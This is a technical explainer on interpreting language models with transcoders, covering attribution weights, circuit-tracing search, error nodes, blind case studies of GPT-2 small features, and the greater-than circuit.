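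The highest-scoring tokens in a feature's de-embedding also may not include the token on which the feature activates. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-block transformer with about 2.9 million parameters, along with a transcoder for its MLP layer. One transcoder feature activates strongly only on line breaks, mostly in lists of declarations in computer code. However, the line-break token has only a small positive score, and many other tokens score higher. The most extreme scores are negative and belong to other whitespace tokens.

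The feature gets most of its positive input through attention, and this input indicates that the text is code. Line breaks and other whitespace tokens both receive it, but strongly negative direct weights cancel it on the others, so the feature activates only on line breaks. A researcher who looked only at the top of the de-embedding would have missed these negative weights.

### Conditions on the later feature

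The weight shows how much the earlier feature changes the input to the later feature's activation function. That change affects the activation only if the later feature is on.

Suppose the later feature in the worked example has a bias of −1 and receives no contributions except the earlier feature's. On the first input, its activation is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25. On the second, the sum is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the feature is off and the contribution of 0.75 has no effect. On the first input, removing the earlier feature lowers the later feature's activation by 1.25, not 2.25, because an activation can't fall below zero. JumpReLU's thresholds and TopK's limit on the number of active features add conditions that the weight doesn't include.

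For the Polish-surname feature, the weights alone can show that an English surname pushes the later feature in the same direction, but not whether a Polish surname is always enough to activate it. That depends on what the rest of the text contributes.

### Routes that the weight leaves out

The weight $f_{dec,i} \cdot f'_{enc}$ covers only the direct path, where the earlier feature writes to the residual stream and the later feature reads from it at the same position. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish this path from paths through attention heads and indirect paths through other features.

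The direct weight can have the opposite sign from the total effect. Suppose an earlier feature has a direct weight of −0.2 to a later one, and a weight of 2 to an intermediate feature, which has a weight of 1 to the later one. If all three are active, one more unit of the earlier feature changes the later one by −0.2 + 2 × 1 = 1.8. Researchers find these indirect routes by applying the formula repeatedly. Each intermediate step requires another feature to be active, so the result holds for a particular text rather than for all texts.

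### Transcoder error and LayerNorm

The derivation replaces the earlier MLP layer with a transcoder, so the weights describe the model only as accurately as the transcoder does, and they do not show the transcoder's errors.

The errors can be much larger on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. On the scrambled words, almost everything their attributions identified was reconstruction error rather than features, so they couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. A weight that is the same on every input may therefore describe the model better on some inputs than on others.

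LayerNorm requires another approximation. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies fixed weights and constants. All of these steps are linear except the division. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the division as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate for each input by comparing the vector's length before and after LayerNorm.

On a single token, this constant multiplies every contribution to a later feature equally, so it doesn't change which earlier feature contributes most. But it affects comparisons between tokens. If LayerNorm multiplies the stream by 0.5 on one token and by 0.25 on another, an attribution of 2.25 becomes about 1.13 on the first and 0.56 on the second. For the same reason, de-embedding scores can be too high for tokens with large-norm embeddings, because LayerNorm would shrink those embeddings more than others.

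The constant also changes when a researcher removes something from the stream. Suppose the stream is the sum of one layer's output, of length 3, and a perpendicular remainder of length 4, which gives it a length of 5. Removing the output reduces the stream's length to 4, so LayerNorm makes the remainder 25 per cent larger than before. An attribution that keeps the constant fixed doesn't predict this increase.

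Ameisen and colleagues measured how such approximations affect predictions. They perturbed features in the original model and in a version with cross-layer transcoders, fixed attention scores and fixed normalisation. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The mismatch grew over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions did. The team suspects that the fixed normalisation causes the difference in size. These results suggest that the approximation is safer for ranking contributions than for predicting the size of an intervention's effect.

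### Large weights between features that never meet

Even an exact weight can be irrelevant to what the model does. A transcoder for GPT-2 small has 24,576 decoder vectors in a space of only 768 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular to a given encoder vector. If these were random unit vectors, a typical dot product would be about 0.04, and the largest of the 24,576 would be about 0.15. A feature therefore has many connections that exist only because there are far more vectors than dimensions, which is called interference.

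A large weight between two features doesn't affect predictions if the features are never active on the same text. A feature for Arabic script could have such a weight to one for French grammar. But this connection would still appear near the top of a list sorted by weight. Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest weights were to features with no clear relation to games.

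One remedy is to consider only features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for 10,000 addition problems, keeping the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 had large positive weights to features for sums that end in 5.

Another is to multiply each weight by a measure of how active the earlier feature is when the later one is active. With $V$ for the weight, their version is

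$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,z']}{\mathbb{E}[z']}\,V$$

The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, with each token weighted by the later feature's activation. Suppose one earlier feature has a weight of 3 but is never active with the later feature. Another has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 1 when the later feature is active. The corrected values are 0 and 0.5, which reverses their ranking. For the game-name feature, the correction removed many unrelated connections and kept a sensible one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

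The correction has weaknesses. The corrected value depends on the texts used to calculate the averages, so it is no longer input-invariant. Some connections with tiny weights also rank highly after the correction because their features are often active together. The correction also misses inhibition. If an earlier feature has a large negative weight and always turns the later feature off, the two are never active together, so the corrected value is zero even though the connection is important.

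Turner and colleagues tested directly which weights matter in their one-block model. The model has no LayerNorm, so the results don't depend on approximating it. They calculated about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, including those that pass through attention. They estimated each weight's effect on the model's predictions and, for a sample of weights, measured whether removing each one raised or lowered the loss.

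The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output is the one that makes "utions" more likely as the next token. That continuation never occurs in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse, though other parts of the model usually outweigh it. The connection bypasses the transcoder, so the transcoder's features can't be responsible for it.

Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss far more, so the size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance. Size is still somewhat informative, since a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the punctuation and character fragments one would expect.

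Filtering still leaves far too many weights to read. In a random sample, about 48 per cent of weights lowered the loss on average, although many of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues estimate that tens of millions of useful weights would remain even in this tiny model, and they suspect that better features would help more than better filters. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* proposes preventing the problem by masking most of the weights during training, so that each feature can depend on only a few earlier ones.

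## Tracing a circuit back from one feature

The attribution formula measures how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one on a given token. To find out why an earlier feature is active, a researcher can treat it as the new target, apply the formula again, and continue until the chain reaches the token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues automated this as a search that starts from one feature on one token and builds a graph of the features, attention heads and embeddings that contributed most.

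### The search

Let $f'$ be the encoder vector of the feature to explain. An earlier feature with activation $z$ contributes $z\,(f' \cdot f_{dec})$. While that feature is active, $z$ equals $f_{enc} \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the residual stream it reads from. Its contribution is therefore

$$(f' \cdot f_{dec})(f_{enc} \cdot x + b) = \underbrace{(f' \cdot f_{dec})\,f_{enc}}_{\text{new target vector}} \cdot\; x \;+\; (f' \cdot f_{dec})\,b$$

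The last term is a constant. The rest is a dot product between the residual stream and a single vector, like the expression that started the search, so the same formula can score the components that feed into the earlier feature.

When the search passes through an attention head that gives position $s$ an attention score of $a_{ts}$, the new target vector is $a_{ts} W_{OV}^T f'$, and the search continues from position $s$. The search also multiplies each target vector by the constant that replaces LayerNorm at that point.

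The full procedure has six steps.

1. **Choose** a feature and a token on which it is active. The feature's encoder vector is the first target.
2. **Score** every component that could have contributed: the transcoder features in earlier layers, the attention heads at each position they can read from, and the token's embedding.
3. **Keep** the $N$ components with the highest attributions. Each forms a path of two nodes with the target.
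4. **Replace** the target vector for each path, using the formula for a feature or for a head.
5. **Extend** each path by scoring the components before its last node and adding the top $N$. This gives up to $N^2$ longer paths, of which the search keeps the best $N$.
6. **Repeat** steps 4 and 5 until the search has run for $L$ steps.

For a layer-8 feature in GPT-2 small, the first round covers 196,608 transcoder features at the same position, though nearly all are inactive and score zero. It also covers 108 attention heads at every position up to the current one, which makes 4,104 combinations of head and position at the 38th token. Without the pruning in step 5, the number of paths would grow exponentially. If each node had ten contributors worth keeping, five rounds would produce 100,000 paths.

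A reimplementation of the search that follows the published pseudocode literally would leave out some attention heads. The pseudocode accepts only components from layers with a lower number than the current one, but in GPT-2 attention runs before the MLP layer in the same block, so a head can feed a feature in its own layer. For example, one of the published circuits includes a layer-8 head that feeds layer-8 feature 479.

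### A three-node example

In this invented example, each vector has two numbers, and the graph contains a token embedding E, a feature M in an early layer, and the target feature T in a later layer.

| Node | Encoder vector | Bias | Activation | Written to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | – | – | – | (2, 0.5) |
| M | (1.5, 0) | −1 | 2 | 2 × (0.5, 1) = (1, 2) |
| T | (1, 2) | −1.5 | 7 | – |

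M is the only active feature in its transcoder, which predicts that the MLP layer will write (1, 2). The real layer writes (1, 2.25). T therefore reads (3, 2.75) from the stream, and its activation is 3 + 5.5 − 1.5 = 7.

In the first round, M scores 2 × (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2) = 5, and E scores 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. With $N = 2$, the search keeps both. Nothing comes before E, so only M needs a new target vector. The weight between M and T is 2.5, so the new vector is 2.5 × (1.5, 0) = (3.75, 0). E's dot product with it is 7.5.

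| Path | Attribution |
|---|---|
| M → T | 5 |
| E → T | 3 |
| E → M → T | 7.5 |

The third path has a larger attribution than the first, even though it passes through the same feature. E raises M enough to add 7.5 to T, but M's negative bias reduces that by 2.5.

### Merging the paths into a graph

A list of paths is hard to read because the same node can appear many times. The second part of the algorithm merges the paths into one graph, where a node's attribution is the sum of its attributions across those paths. E contributes 3 to the target directly and 7.5 through M, so its total is 10.5.

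To avoid counting the same attribution twice, the algorithm keeps a set of the prefixes it has already processed, where a prefix is the part of a path from the target back to a given node. It adds an attribution only the first time a prefix appears. M is in two of the three paths, but it reaches T by the same connection in both, so its attribution of 5 is counted once. Counting it twice would give 10. If M also reached T through another feature, that route would have a different prefix, and its attribution would count as well.

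Connections work the same way. The connection from M to T gets 5, the one from E to T gets 3, and the one from E to M gets 7.5.

### What error nodes stand for

The connections into T add up to 8, but T's activation is 7. An error node of −1 attached to T makes up the difference. It combines T's bias of −1.5 with 0.5 from the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to predict. M gets an error node of −2.5 for its own bias. With these additions, the attribution of every node that has inputs equals the sum of what flows into it, and the contributions traced back to E and the error nodes add up to T's activation, 10.5 − 1 − 2.5 = 7.

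Error nodes also include the contributions of paths that the search discards. With $N = 1$, the first round would keep only M, and E's direct contribution of 3 would move into T's error node, raising it from −1 to 2. E's total contribution in the graph would then be 7.5 instead of 10.5. A researcher who saw an error node of 2 couldn't tell whether it came from a poor transcoder, a bias or a discarded path. A small error node doesn't show that the graph is complete either, since discarded contributions of 4 and −4 cancel out.

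Dunefsky and colleagues took the idea of error nodes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which traced circuits through SAE features in Pythia-70M. In that paper, an error node has a narrower meaning: the difference between a vector inside the model and its SAE reconstruction, which came to between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. Because these errors are actual vectors, Marks, Rager and colleagues could remove them and measure the effect, which they did for circuits that make a verb agree with its subject. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those in the MLP and attention outputs did less harm. So an error node can contain information that the behaviour needs, even though nobody can interpret it.

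*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also keeps reconstruction error separate. It writes the residual stream as a sum of features plus one error term for each SAE, so a reader can see which SAE each error comes from.

### A study without seeing the text

A graph like this is useful only if it helps someone understand the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether such graphs do in blind case studies, where they tried to work out what a feature responds to without reading any text that activates it.

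- The researcher may not see the tokens of any prompt. Prompts and positions have only index numbers.
- The researcher may run the model on those prompts and look at the resulting activations and circuits.
- The researcher may use anything that doesn't depend on a prompt, such as the weights between features and de-embeddings.

The rules are mainly meant to prevent confirmation bias. Someone who has already read ten citations on which a feature activates will look for signs of citations in the circuit, and will probably find some among dozens of contributing features. The circuit then seems to explain the feature, even though the explanation came from the texts. Under the blind rules, the guess has to come from the circuit and can be proved wrong by checking it against the texts. The rules also simulate cases where reading the top examples isn't enough, as may happen with more complex features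 in larger models.

The best-documented study is of feature 355 in the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small. The researchers picked it because it was the transcoder's 300th "live" feature, meaning one that activates more than once every ten thousand tokens. They had already practised on the 100th and 200th, where they could see the texts. Choosing by position kept them from picking a feature because it looked easy.

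The trace started from one of the prompts that activated the feature most, number 5,701 in the dataset. The feature's activation was 11.91 at token 37. The search showed contributions from that token and from several earlier ones, including tokens 36, 35 and 31.

Token 37, the current token, was probably a semicolon. Two layer-0 features contributed strongly at this token, and the top tokens in their de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. A layer-6 feature also contributed, and its largest weights from layer 0 came from the same two features.

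**Token 36.** A layer-0 feature contributed through attention. Its de-embedding began with years such as 1973, 1971, 1967 and 1966.

**Token 35.** The contribution came from the layer-6 feature whose layer-0 weights point to surnames in general.

**Token 31.** The top token in the de-embedding of a layer-0 feature was an opening parenthesis.

The clues were, in order, an opening parenthesis, three unknown tokens, a surname, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that the feature activates on semicolons between references in parenthetical citations. A second prompt gave a similar pattern and a small contribution from a layer-0 feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer", an academic publisher.

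Then they looked at the texts. The top examples did include semicolons in citations, and the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The guess was specific and could have been wrong in many ways, so its success is good evidence that the circuit contained real information about the feature.

The guess was also somewhat too narrow. At weaker activations, the feature responded to semicolons inside parentheses in general, not only in citations. The researchers had traced only prompts with strong activations, so they had no evidence of this broader pattern.

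The revealed text also shows a limit of reading features from their weights. GPT-2 never puts a comma in the same token as the word before it, so token 35 was the comma after "Poeck", not part of the surname. The surname feature was active one token after the name, probably because attention had carried information about the name to that position. The direct weights from layer 0 correctly suggested what the feature is about, but they probably weren't what activated it on this prompt.

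The same researchers ran a small, rough check of how far such weights can be trusted. For each of two later features, they listed the earlier features with the largest weights and those with the largest average attributions over a dataset, then measured how much the two lists overlapped.

| Connection | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to a layer-5 feature | 60% | 50% | 44% |
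| Layer 2 to a layer-8 feature | 30% | 25% | 14% |

The weights are informative, because two random lists of ten out of 24,576 features would almost never share a member. But in the second case, seven of the ten features with the largest weights were not among the ten that contributed most in practice. So labelling a feature from its two largest weights, as the researchers did for the surname feature, can produce a wrong label. Two examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

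### The restricted version

The blind rules have a loophole. Layer-0 features tend to respond to a single token wherever it occurs, so a researcher can nearly reconstruct the hidden prompt by listing the layer-0 features active at each position and looking up their de-embeddings, without searching through the model's layers. Guessing that a feature responds to citations is much less impressive if the researcher has already reconstructed a citation this way.

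To close the loophole, Dunefsky and colleagues also ran restricted blind case studies, in which they could not use any information about which layer-0 features were active on a prompt. They could still use the weights from layer-0 features to later ones, since those weights are the same for every prompt.

The citation study followed the looser rules and relied heavily on evidence the restricted rules forbid. The direct evidence for the year and the parenthesis, and part of the evidence for the semicolon, came from layer-0 features active on the prompt. Under the restricted rules, the two layer-6 features would still have been evidence for a semicolon and a surname, but the researchers would have had to find the year and the parenthesis another way, such as through the weights of other middle-layer features.

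### How many studies succeeded

The paper gives inconsistent numbers for these studies. The main text first mentions nine but later describes six of "the eight" as restricted. A table in the appendix lists nine, two blind and seven restricted. Six out of eight also leaves two unrestricted studies, so the researchers most likely added one restricted study and didn't update the sentence.

The table lists five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly right and two as failures. Most of the studies used the stricter rules, so the loophole can't explain the results as a whole. A correct guess is also very unlikely to happen by chance, because a transcoder feature could respond to almost anything.

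The researchers also released the code for a blind study that failed. The feature activates on economic statistics, but they did not work this out before seeing the texts. They call it a "local-context" feature. Features that depend on surrounding context are plausibly harder to guess than features for particular tokens, because most clues in these studies amount to lists of tokens. For example, numbers and percentage signs appear in economic statistics, but also in sports results and recipes.

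Nine studies are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If the nine features were a random sample, five full successes would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 21 to 86 per cent. Counting the two partial successes as well would give about 40 to 97 per cent. All nine features also came from one layer of one small model, and the people who made the guesses also judged them. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that more systematic analysis would strengthen their results.

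Nobody attempted the same features under the same rules with SAEs and patching, or with de-embeddings alone, so the studies don't show how much of the success depended on tracing through transcoders. A larger test could have a language model make restricted guesses for several hundred features, then score the guesses on new texts with the detection test used for automated interpretability. Individual guesses would be easy to check by hand on the website Neuronpedia, which has pages for the GPT-2 small transcoders that Dunefsky and Chlenski released with *Transcoders Enable Fine-Grained Interpretable Circuit Analysis for Language Models*.

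### What a greedy search misses

The search is greedy because it discards paths after each round without checking where they would have led. This keeps the search fast but can remove important parts of a circuit in at least three ways.

Many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose three features each contribute 1 to the target and forty others each contribute 0.2. With $N = 3$, the graph shows only those three features, although the other forty contribute 8 of the total 11.

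The search can also miss a cause whose contribution is split across several paths. If an opening parenthesis contributes 0.4 through each of ten attention heads, its total contribution of 4 may be the largest of any token. But if $N$ other components each score above 0.4, the search discards all ten paths in the first round. Merging can't restore them, because it adds up only the paths the search kept.

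Finally, a feature with a small contribution can have large opposing inputs. In the three-node example, E's path through M had a higher attribution than M itself. In a more extreme case, a year token might raise a middle feature enough to add 6 to the target, while another token lowers it enough to subtract 5.5. The middle feature then contributes only 0.5. If the search drops that feature, the graph omits both tokens' paths through it, although removing the year could have a large effect.

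In a study of a feature that mostly activates on the word "caught", the researchers found that the greedy search did not capture everything the model was doing. They could have raised $N$, but they would then have had more nodes to interpret.

Results from Marks and colleagues suggest this trade-off can be severe. They used SAE features and a cutoff on each node's estimated effect instead of a path search. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, they set the cutoff high enough to leave a circuit of 86 nodes, which they could label by hand. With everything outside the circuit fixed at its average, the model kept only 21 per cent of its performance on the task, where zero is its performance with every node averaged. The blind studies include no such measurement, so we can't say how much of feature 355's activation the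 labelled nodes account for.

Later software avoids the greedy search. *circuit-tracer*, a code library that implements the attribution method of Ameisen and colleagues, calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every other active feature and on the model's output scores, so it can find strong connections that lie behind a weak one. A person still has to simplify the graph to read it, but can take the whole graph into account when doing so.

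### What else the traced graph leaves open

The search keeps attention scores fixed, so even a larger $N$ wouldn't show why an attention head in the citation study attended to the parenthesis six positions back. The head's attention might depend on whether the parenthesis is still open, or the head might attend to any recent parenthesis. Both mechanisms could produce the same graph on this prompt, though they would behave differently on a semicolon just after a closed citation.

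The paths are also only as accurate as the transcoders they pass through. When the researchers replaced all twelve MLP layers of GPT-2 small with transcoders, the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. Keeping the original MLPs in layers 0 and 11, where the transcoders had the largest reconstruction errors, reduced it to 4.06. Errors build up across layers when every MLP is replaced, but not during tracing, where each transcoder receives the original model's activations. Still, most of the clues in the blind studies come from layer 0, where the transcoder is one of the two least accurate.

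Reading the top texts can confirm that feature 355 responds to semicolons in citations, but not that the traced route causes the response. To test the route, a researcher could replace the year or the parenthesis in a prompt with another token and check whether the feature's activation falls by about as much as the graph predicts. Suppressing the layer-6 surname feature would test that part of the route more directly.

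## Early circuits found in small language models

Each blind study explained a single feature. Dunefsky and colleagues also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small completes a range of years. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model usually continues with two digits that make a later year. This was a useful test case because another team had already traced the behaviour through the model's neurons, so the new results could be compared with theirs.

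### The greater-than circuit in neurons

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". With $s$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability that the model gives to the two-digit ending $y$, they scored each answer by

$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

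The score ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817. Its probabilities rose sharply just after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because few wars or dynasties in its training text lasted longer.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the parts of the model responsible. They gave one connection the values it would have if the start year ended in 01, and left the others unchanged. If the connection matters, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 instead raises the probability of almost every year, including wrong ones, and the score falls.

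The circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers (8 to 11, counting from 0). When only the circuit's connections received the real start year and everything else received 01, the model still scored 0.727. When the circuit's connections received 01 and everything else received the real start year, it scored −0.366.

The attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers do the comparison. The MLP in layer 10 affects the output mostly through its direct connection. Patching that connection cut performance by 56 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for patching its route through later layers.

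Hanna and colleagues could patch most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 with almost no effect. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than, but none did so alone. The layer should make "30" more likely after "from 1712 to 17" and less likely after "from 1745 to 17". A single neuron can't do both with positive activations, because its activation only scales a fixed vector of output weights.

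The team could not tell whether the layer compares numbers or works more like a lookup table. The circuit was not a general ability to compare years, because when a sentence gave the year a war ended and asked for the year it started, GPT-2 small used the same circuit and wrongly predicted a later year.

### Direct logit attribution

To connect a transcoder feature to the next token, researchers use direct logit attribution. A logit is the model's score for one possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 calculates each logit as the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token, called its unembedding. Because the stream is a sum, a feature with activation $z$ and decoder vector $f_{dec}$ directly adds

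$$z\,(f_{dec} \cdot u_y)$$

to the logit of token $y$, where $u_y$ is that token's unembedding. This is the attribution formula for two features with an unembedding in place of the later encoder vector, and it also treats the final LayerNorm as multiplication by a constant.

In a hypothetical example, a feature has a dot product of −1 with the unembedding of "20" and +1 with that of "60". At an activation of 2, it lowers the logit of "20" by 2 and raises the logit of "60" by 2. The ratio of the two probabilities depends on the difference between the logits, which shifts by 4 in favor of "60", so the probability of "60" relative to "20" is multiplied by $e^4 \approx 55$. A feature that adds 3 to both logits leaves the ratio unchanged.

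The method misses any effect a feature has through later layers. Only layer 11 comes after MLP 10, and the patching results suggest that most of MLP 10's effect is direct.

### What the features in MLP 10 respond to

Dunefsky and colleagues first traced one prompt with their greedy search. The features with high attributions were in MLP 10 and received their input from earlier features through head 1 of layer 9, which is also in the neuron-level circuit.

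They then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked the MLP 10 transcoder's features by the variance of their activations across the prompts. A feature with the same activation on every prompt gives the model no information about which years are later, so high variance is a reasonable first filter.

The most variable features received much of their input from layer-0 features that respond to two-digit numbers. This was true of both the attributions on the prompts and the weights through head 1 of layer 9, which do not depend on the prompt. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance.

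For each feature in MLP 10, the researchers next calculated two numbers for every ending from 00 to 99.

- **How strongly that ending would activate the feature.** They took the ten layer-0 features with the largest weights to it through the head, and added up their de-embedding scores for that ending, each multiplied by its weight.
- **How much the feature raises that ending as an answer.** This is its direct logit attribution.

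Each of the three features with the highest variance activates most on certain endings, raises the ones just after them, and lowers earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that MLP 10 works approximately through a small set of such features, each activating on a range of start years and raising the years that follow.

Features that each respond to a range of start years can together solve the problem that no single neuron could. Suppose one feature activates on start years from 1700 to 1729 and raises endings above 30, while another activates from 1730 to 1759 and raises endings above 60. The first raises "50" when the start year is 1712, and the second lowers it when the start year is 1755. These two features would still be wrong for many years near the edge of a range, so a sharp cutoff needs more features with overlapping ranges.

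This account resembles a lookup table, but it doesn't establish whether GPT-2 uses one. Every transcoder feature has a single decoder vector, so a transcoder can only represent greater-than as a sum of fixed patterns, whatever the original layer does. The analysis also covers only the input from one head. Hanna and colleagues found that the last MLP layers depend heavily on earlier MLP layers, so the features in MLP 10 may get part of their information about the year from those layers.

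### The comparison with neurons

The researchers then tested whether describing MLP 10 takes fewer transcoder features than neurons. They took the 100 features and the 100 neurons with the highest variance on the prompts. For each $k$ from 1 to 100, they kept the top $k$ features or neurons, set all the others in the layer to zero, and measured the model's average score.

With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features did better than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to match that. At about 24 features, however, the transcoder's score dropped sharply because of feature 5315, which ranked 24th by variance. Removing it eliminated the drop, but the transcoder still never matched the original model, with or without a limit on the number of features.

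Feature 5315 raises the logits of all the two-digit endings by about the same amount. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest that this might explain the damage, but the explanation is incomplete. They calculate the score from the probabilities of only the 100 two-digit endings, rescaled to add up to one. Adding the same amount to all 100 logits leaves those probabilities unchanged, so a feature that did exactly that would have no direct effect on the score. The harm must come from small differences in how much the feature raises each ending, from what layer 11 does with the feature's output, or from the final LayerNorm, which shrinks every other contribution when a feature adds a large vector to the residual stream.

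The feature may even be useful to GPT-2 itself. Before the model can predict a later year, it has to predict that a two-digit number comes next, and a feature that makes all two-digit numbers more likely would help with that. The score doesn't measure this benefit. Removing the feature is therefore a reasonable way to find the cause of the drop, but it is weak evidence that the transcoder had learned something wrong, particularly since the researchers chose the feature after seeing the results on the same 100 prompts.

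The comparison may also have been too hard on the neurons, for two reasons.

- *Setting units to zero.* Most neurons are at least slightly active on every token, so zeroing about 3,000 of them also removes their average output, which layer 11 normally receives. Most transcoder features are already at zero. Replacing each unit with its average over the prompts would have been fairer.
- *Ranking by variance.* A neuron with a small, variable activation and large output weights can matter more than one with the opposite. Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by their measured effect on the score, and the best ten were already enough for a rough greater-than.

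The result therefore supports only the claim that, under this ranking and kind of ablation, a few features describe MLP 10's part in the task better than the same number of neurons. Hanna and Ameisen point to later work that traces circuits with neurons alone, so a sparse circuit doesn't prove that transcoders are necessary.

### What the transcoder loses

The gap between the full transcoder and the original model comes from the transcoder's reconstruction error, not from the choice of $k$, since the full transcoder uses every feature. That error includes some of what MLP 10 contributes to the task. Anyone who plans to explain a behaviour with transcoders can first run the task with the transcoder in place and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

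Two of the blind case studies show how such errors can affect a single feature. Feature 235 in layer 8 activates on "caught" almost only when the word is a participle. In the original model, its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the values were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders preserved the feature's response to the word but lost much of the distinction between its two uses.

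The errors weakened the citation feature's response but did not change its pattern. The feature activated at 12.48 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and at 12.13 without the first comma. With transcoders in the earlier layers, both values fell to about 4.9. Removing the comma made little difference in either case, which fits the traced circuits, where no comma feature appeared.

### Brackets, repeated words and names

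In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, published in May 2024, Xuyang Ge and colleagues at Fudan University traced circuits in the same model with different tools. They trained transcoders for all twelve MLP layers and SAEs for the attention outputs and the residual stream. Each had 24,576 features and was trained on a billion tokens for about 20 hours, far longer than Dunefsky and colleagues trained their GPT-2 transcoders.

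| Layer | Active features per token | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 94% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 49 | 82% | 86% |
| 6 | 90 | 73% | 83% |
| 10 | 95 | 80% | 82% |
| 11 | 79 | 80% | 77% |

The layer-0 transcoder was the most accurate by this measure and used the fewest features. From layer 3 on, the transcoders left between a fifth and just over a quarter of the variance unexplained, despite the longer training.

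Hierarchical Attribution searches for a circuit by working backwards from the output and dropping every node whose attribution is below a threshold. It drops nodes during the backward pass, so the attributions of earlier nodes don't include effects that would have passed through the dropped ones. The usual method calculates all the attributions first and removes nodes afterwards. Across 20 prompts and 30 thresholds, Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the correct answer's logit than the usual method did with the same number of nodes.

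The first circuit tracks brackets. An SAE feature on the attention output of layer 1 activates on tokens inside square brackets, and more strongly in nested ones. Ge and colleagues tested it on strings such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". A layer-0 transcoder feature for the opening bracket contributed 104 per cent of its activation at "1", 103 per cent at "2" and 314 per cent at "3". These shares exceed 100 per cent because other contributions are negative. At "3", one bracket has already closed, and a feature for "]" cancels much of what the opening brackets add. On average, 84 per cent of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head.

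The second circuit repeats a pattern from earlier in the text. In "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", a feature on the second "Web" predicts the "M" that followed the first one. A layer-0 transcoder feature for "M" supplies 35 per cent of the first feature's activation, and seven related features supply another 33 per cent, mostly through one attention head in layer 5.

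Ge and colleagues also explained why that head attends to the first "M", which attributions with fixed attention scores can't do. Before normalisation, a head's score for two positions is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. A pair with activations $z_p$ and $z_q$ and decoder vectors $d_p$ and $d_q$ contributes

$$z_p\, z_q\,(d_p \cdot W_{QK}\, d_q)$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The largest contributions paired a feature for "Web" at the current token with a feature meaning "the previous token was Web" at the first "M". This is the kind of step that was missing from the "Aunt Sally" example.

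The third circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads that do this, and the feature circuits largely matched those findings. But when Ge and colleagues swapped the first two names, GPT-2 small used the same heads with different features. If "Mary" comes after "and", the model marks it as the second of two linked names, then attends to that mark when it reaches the end of the sentence. If "Mary" comes first, the model relies on a feature for the apparent main topic of the text. A circuit drawn only in attention heads would show the same mechanism for both prompts.

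All of these percentages are attributions in a version of GPT-2 small that runs on transcoders. Ge and colleagues see an advantage in not having to remove anything from the model, because other components can compensate for a removed one and hide its importance. But this also means they did not test the circuits in the original model. They acknowledge that the circuits are specific to particular inputs and might not generalise.

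### Per-layer transcoders in newer models

Later studies apply the same approach to larger models and test the results more directly. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to ask whether a model chooses a word before reaching it. For example, the correct next word after "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an" because the word after that is "accountant".

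The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. Its circuits contained features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article, and these fed into features that make "a" or "an" more likely.

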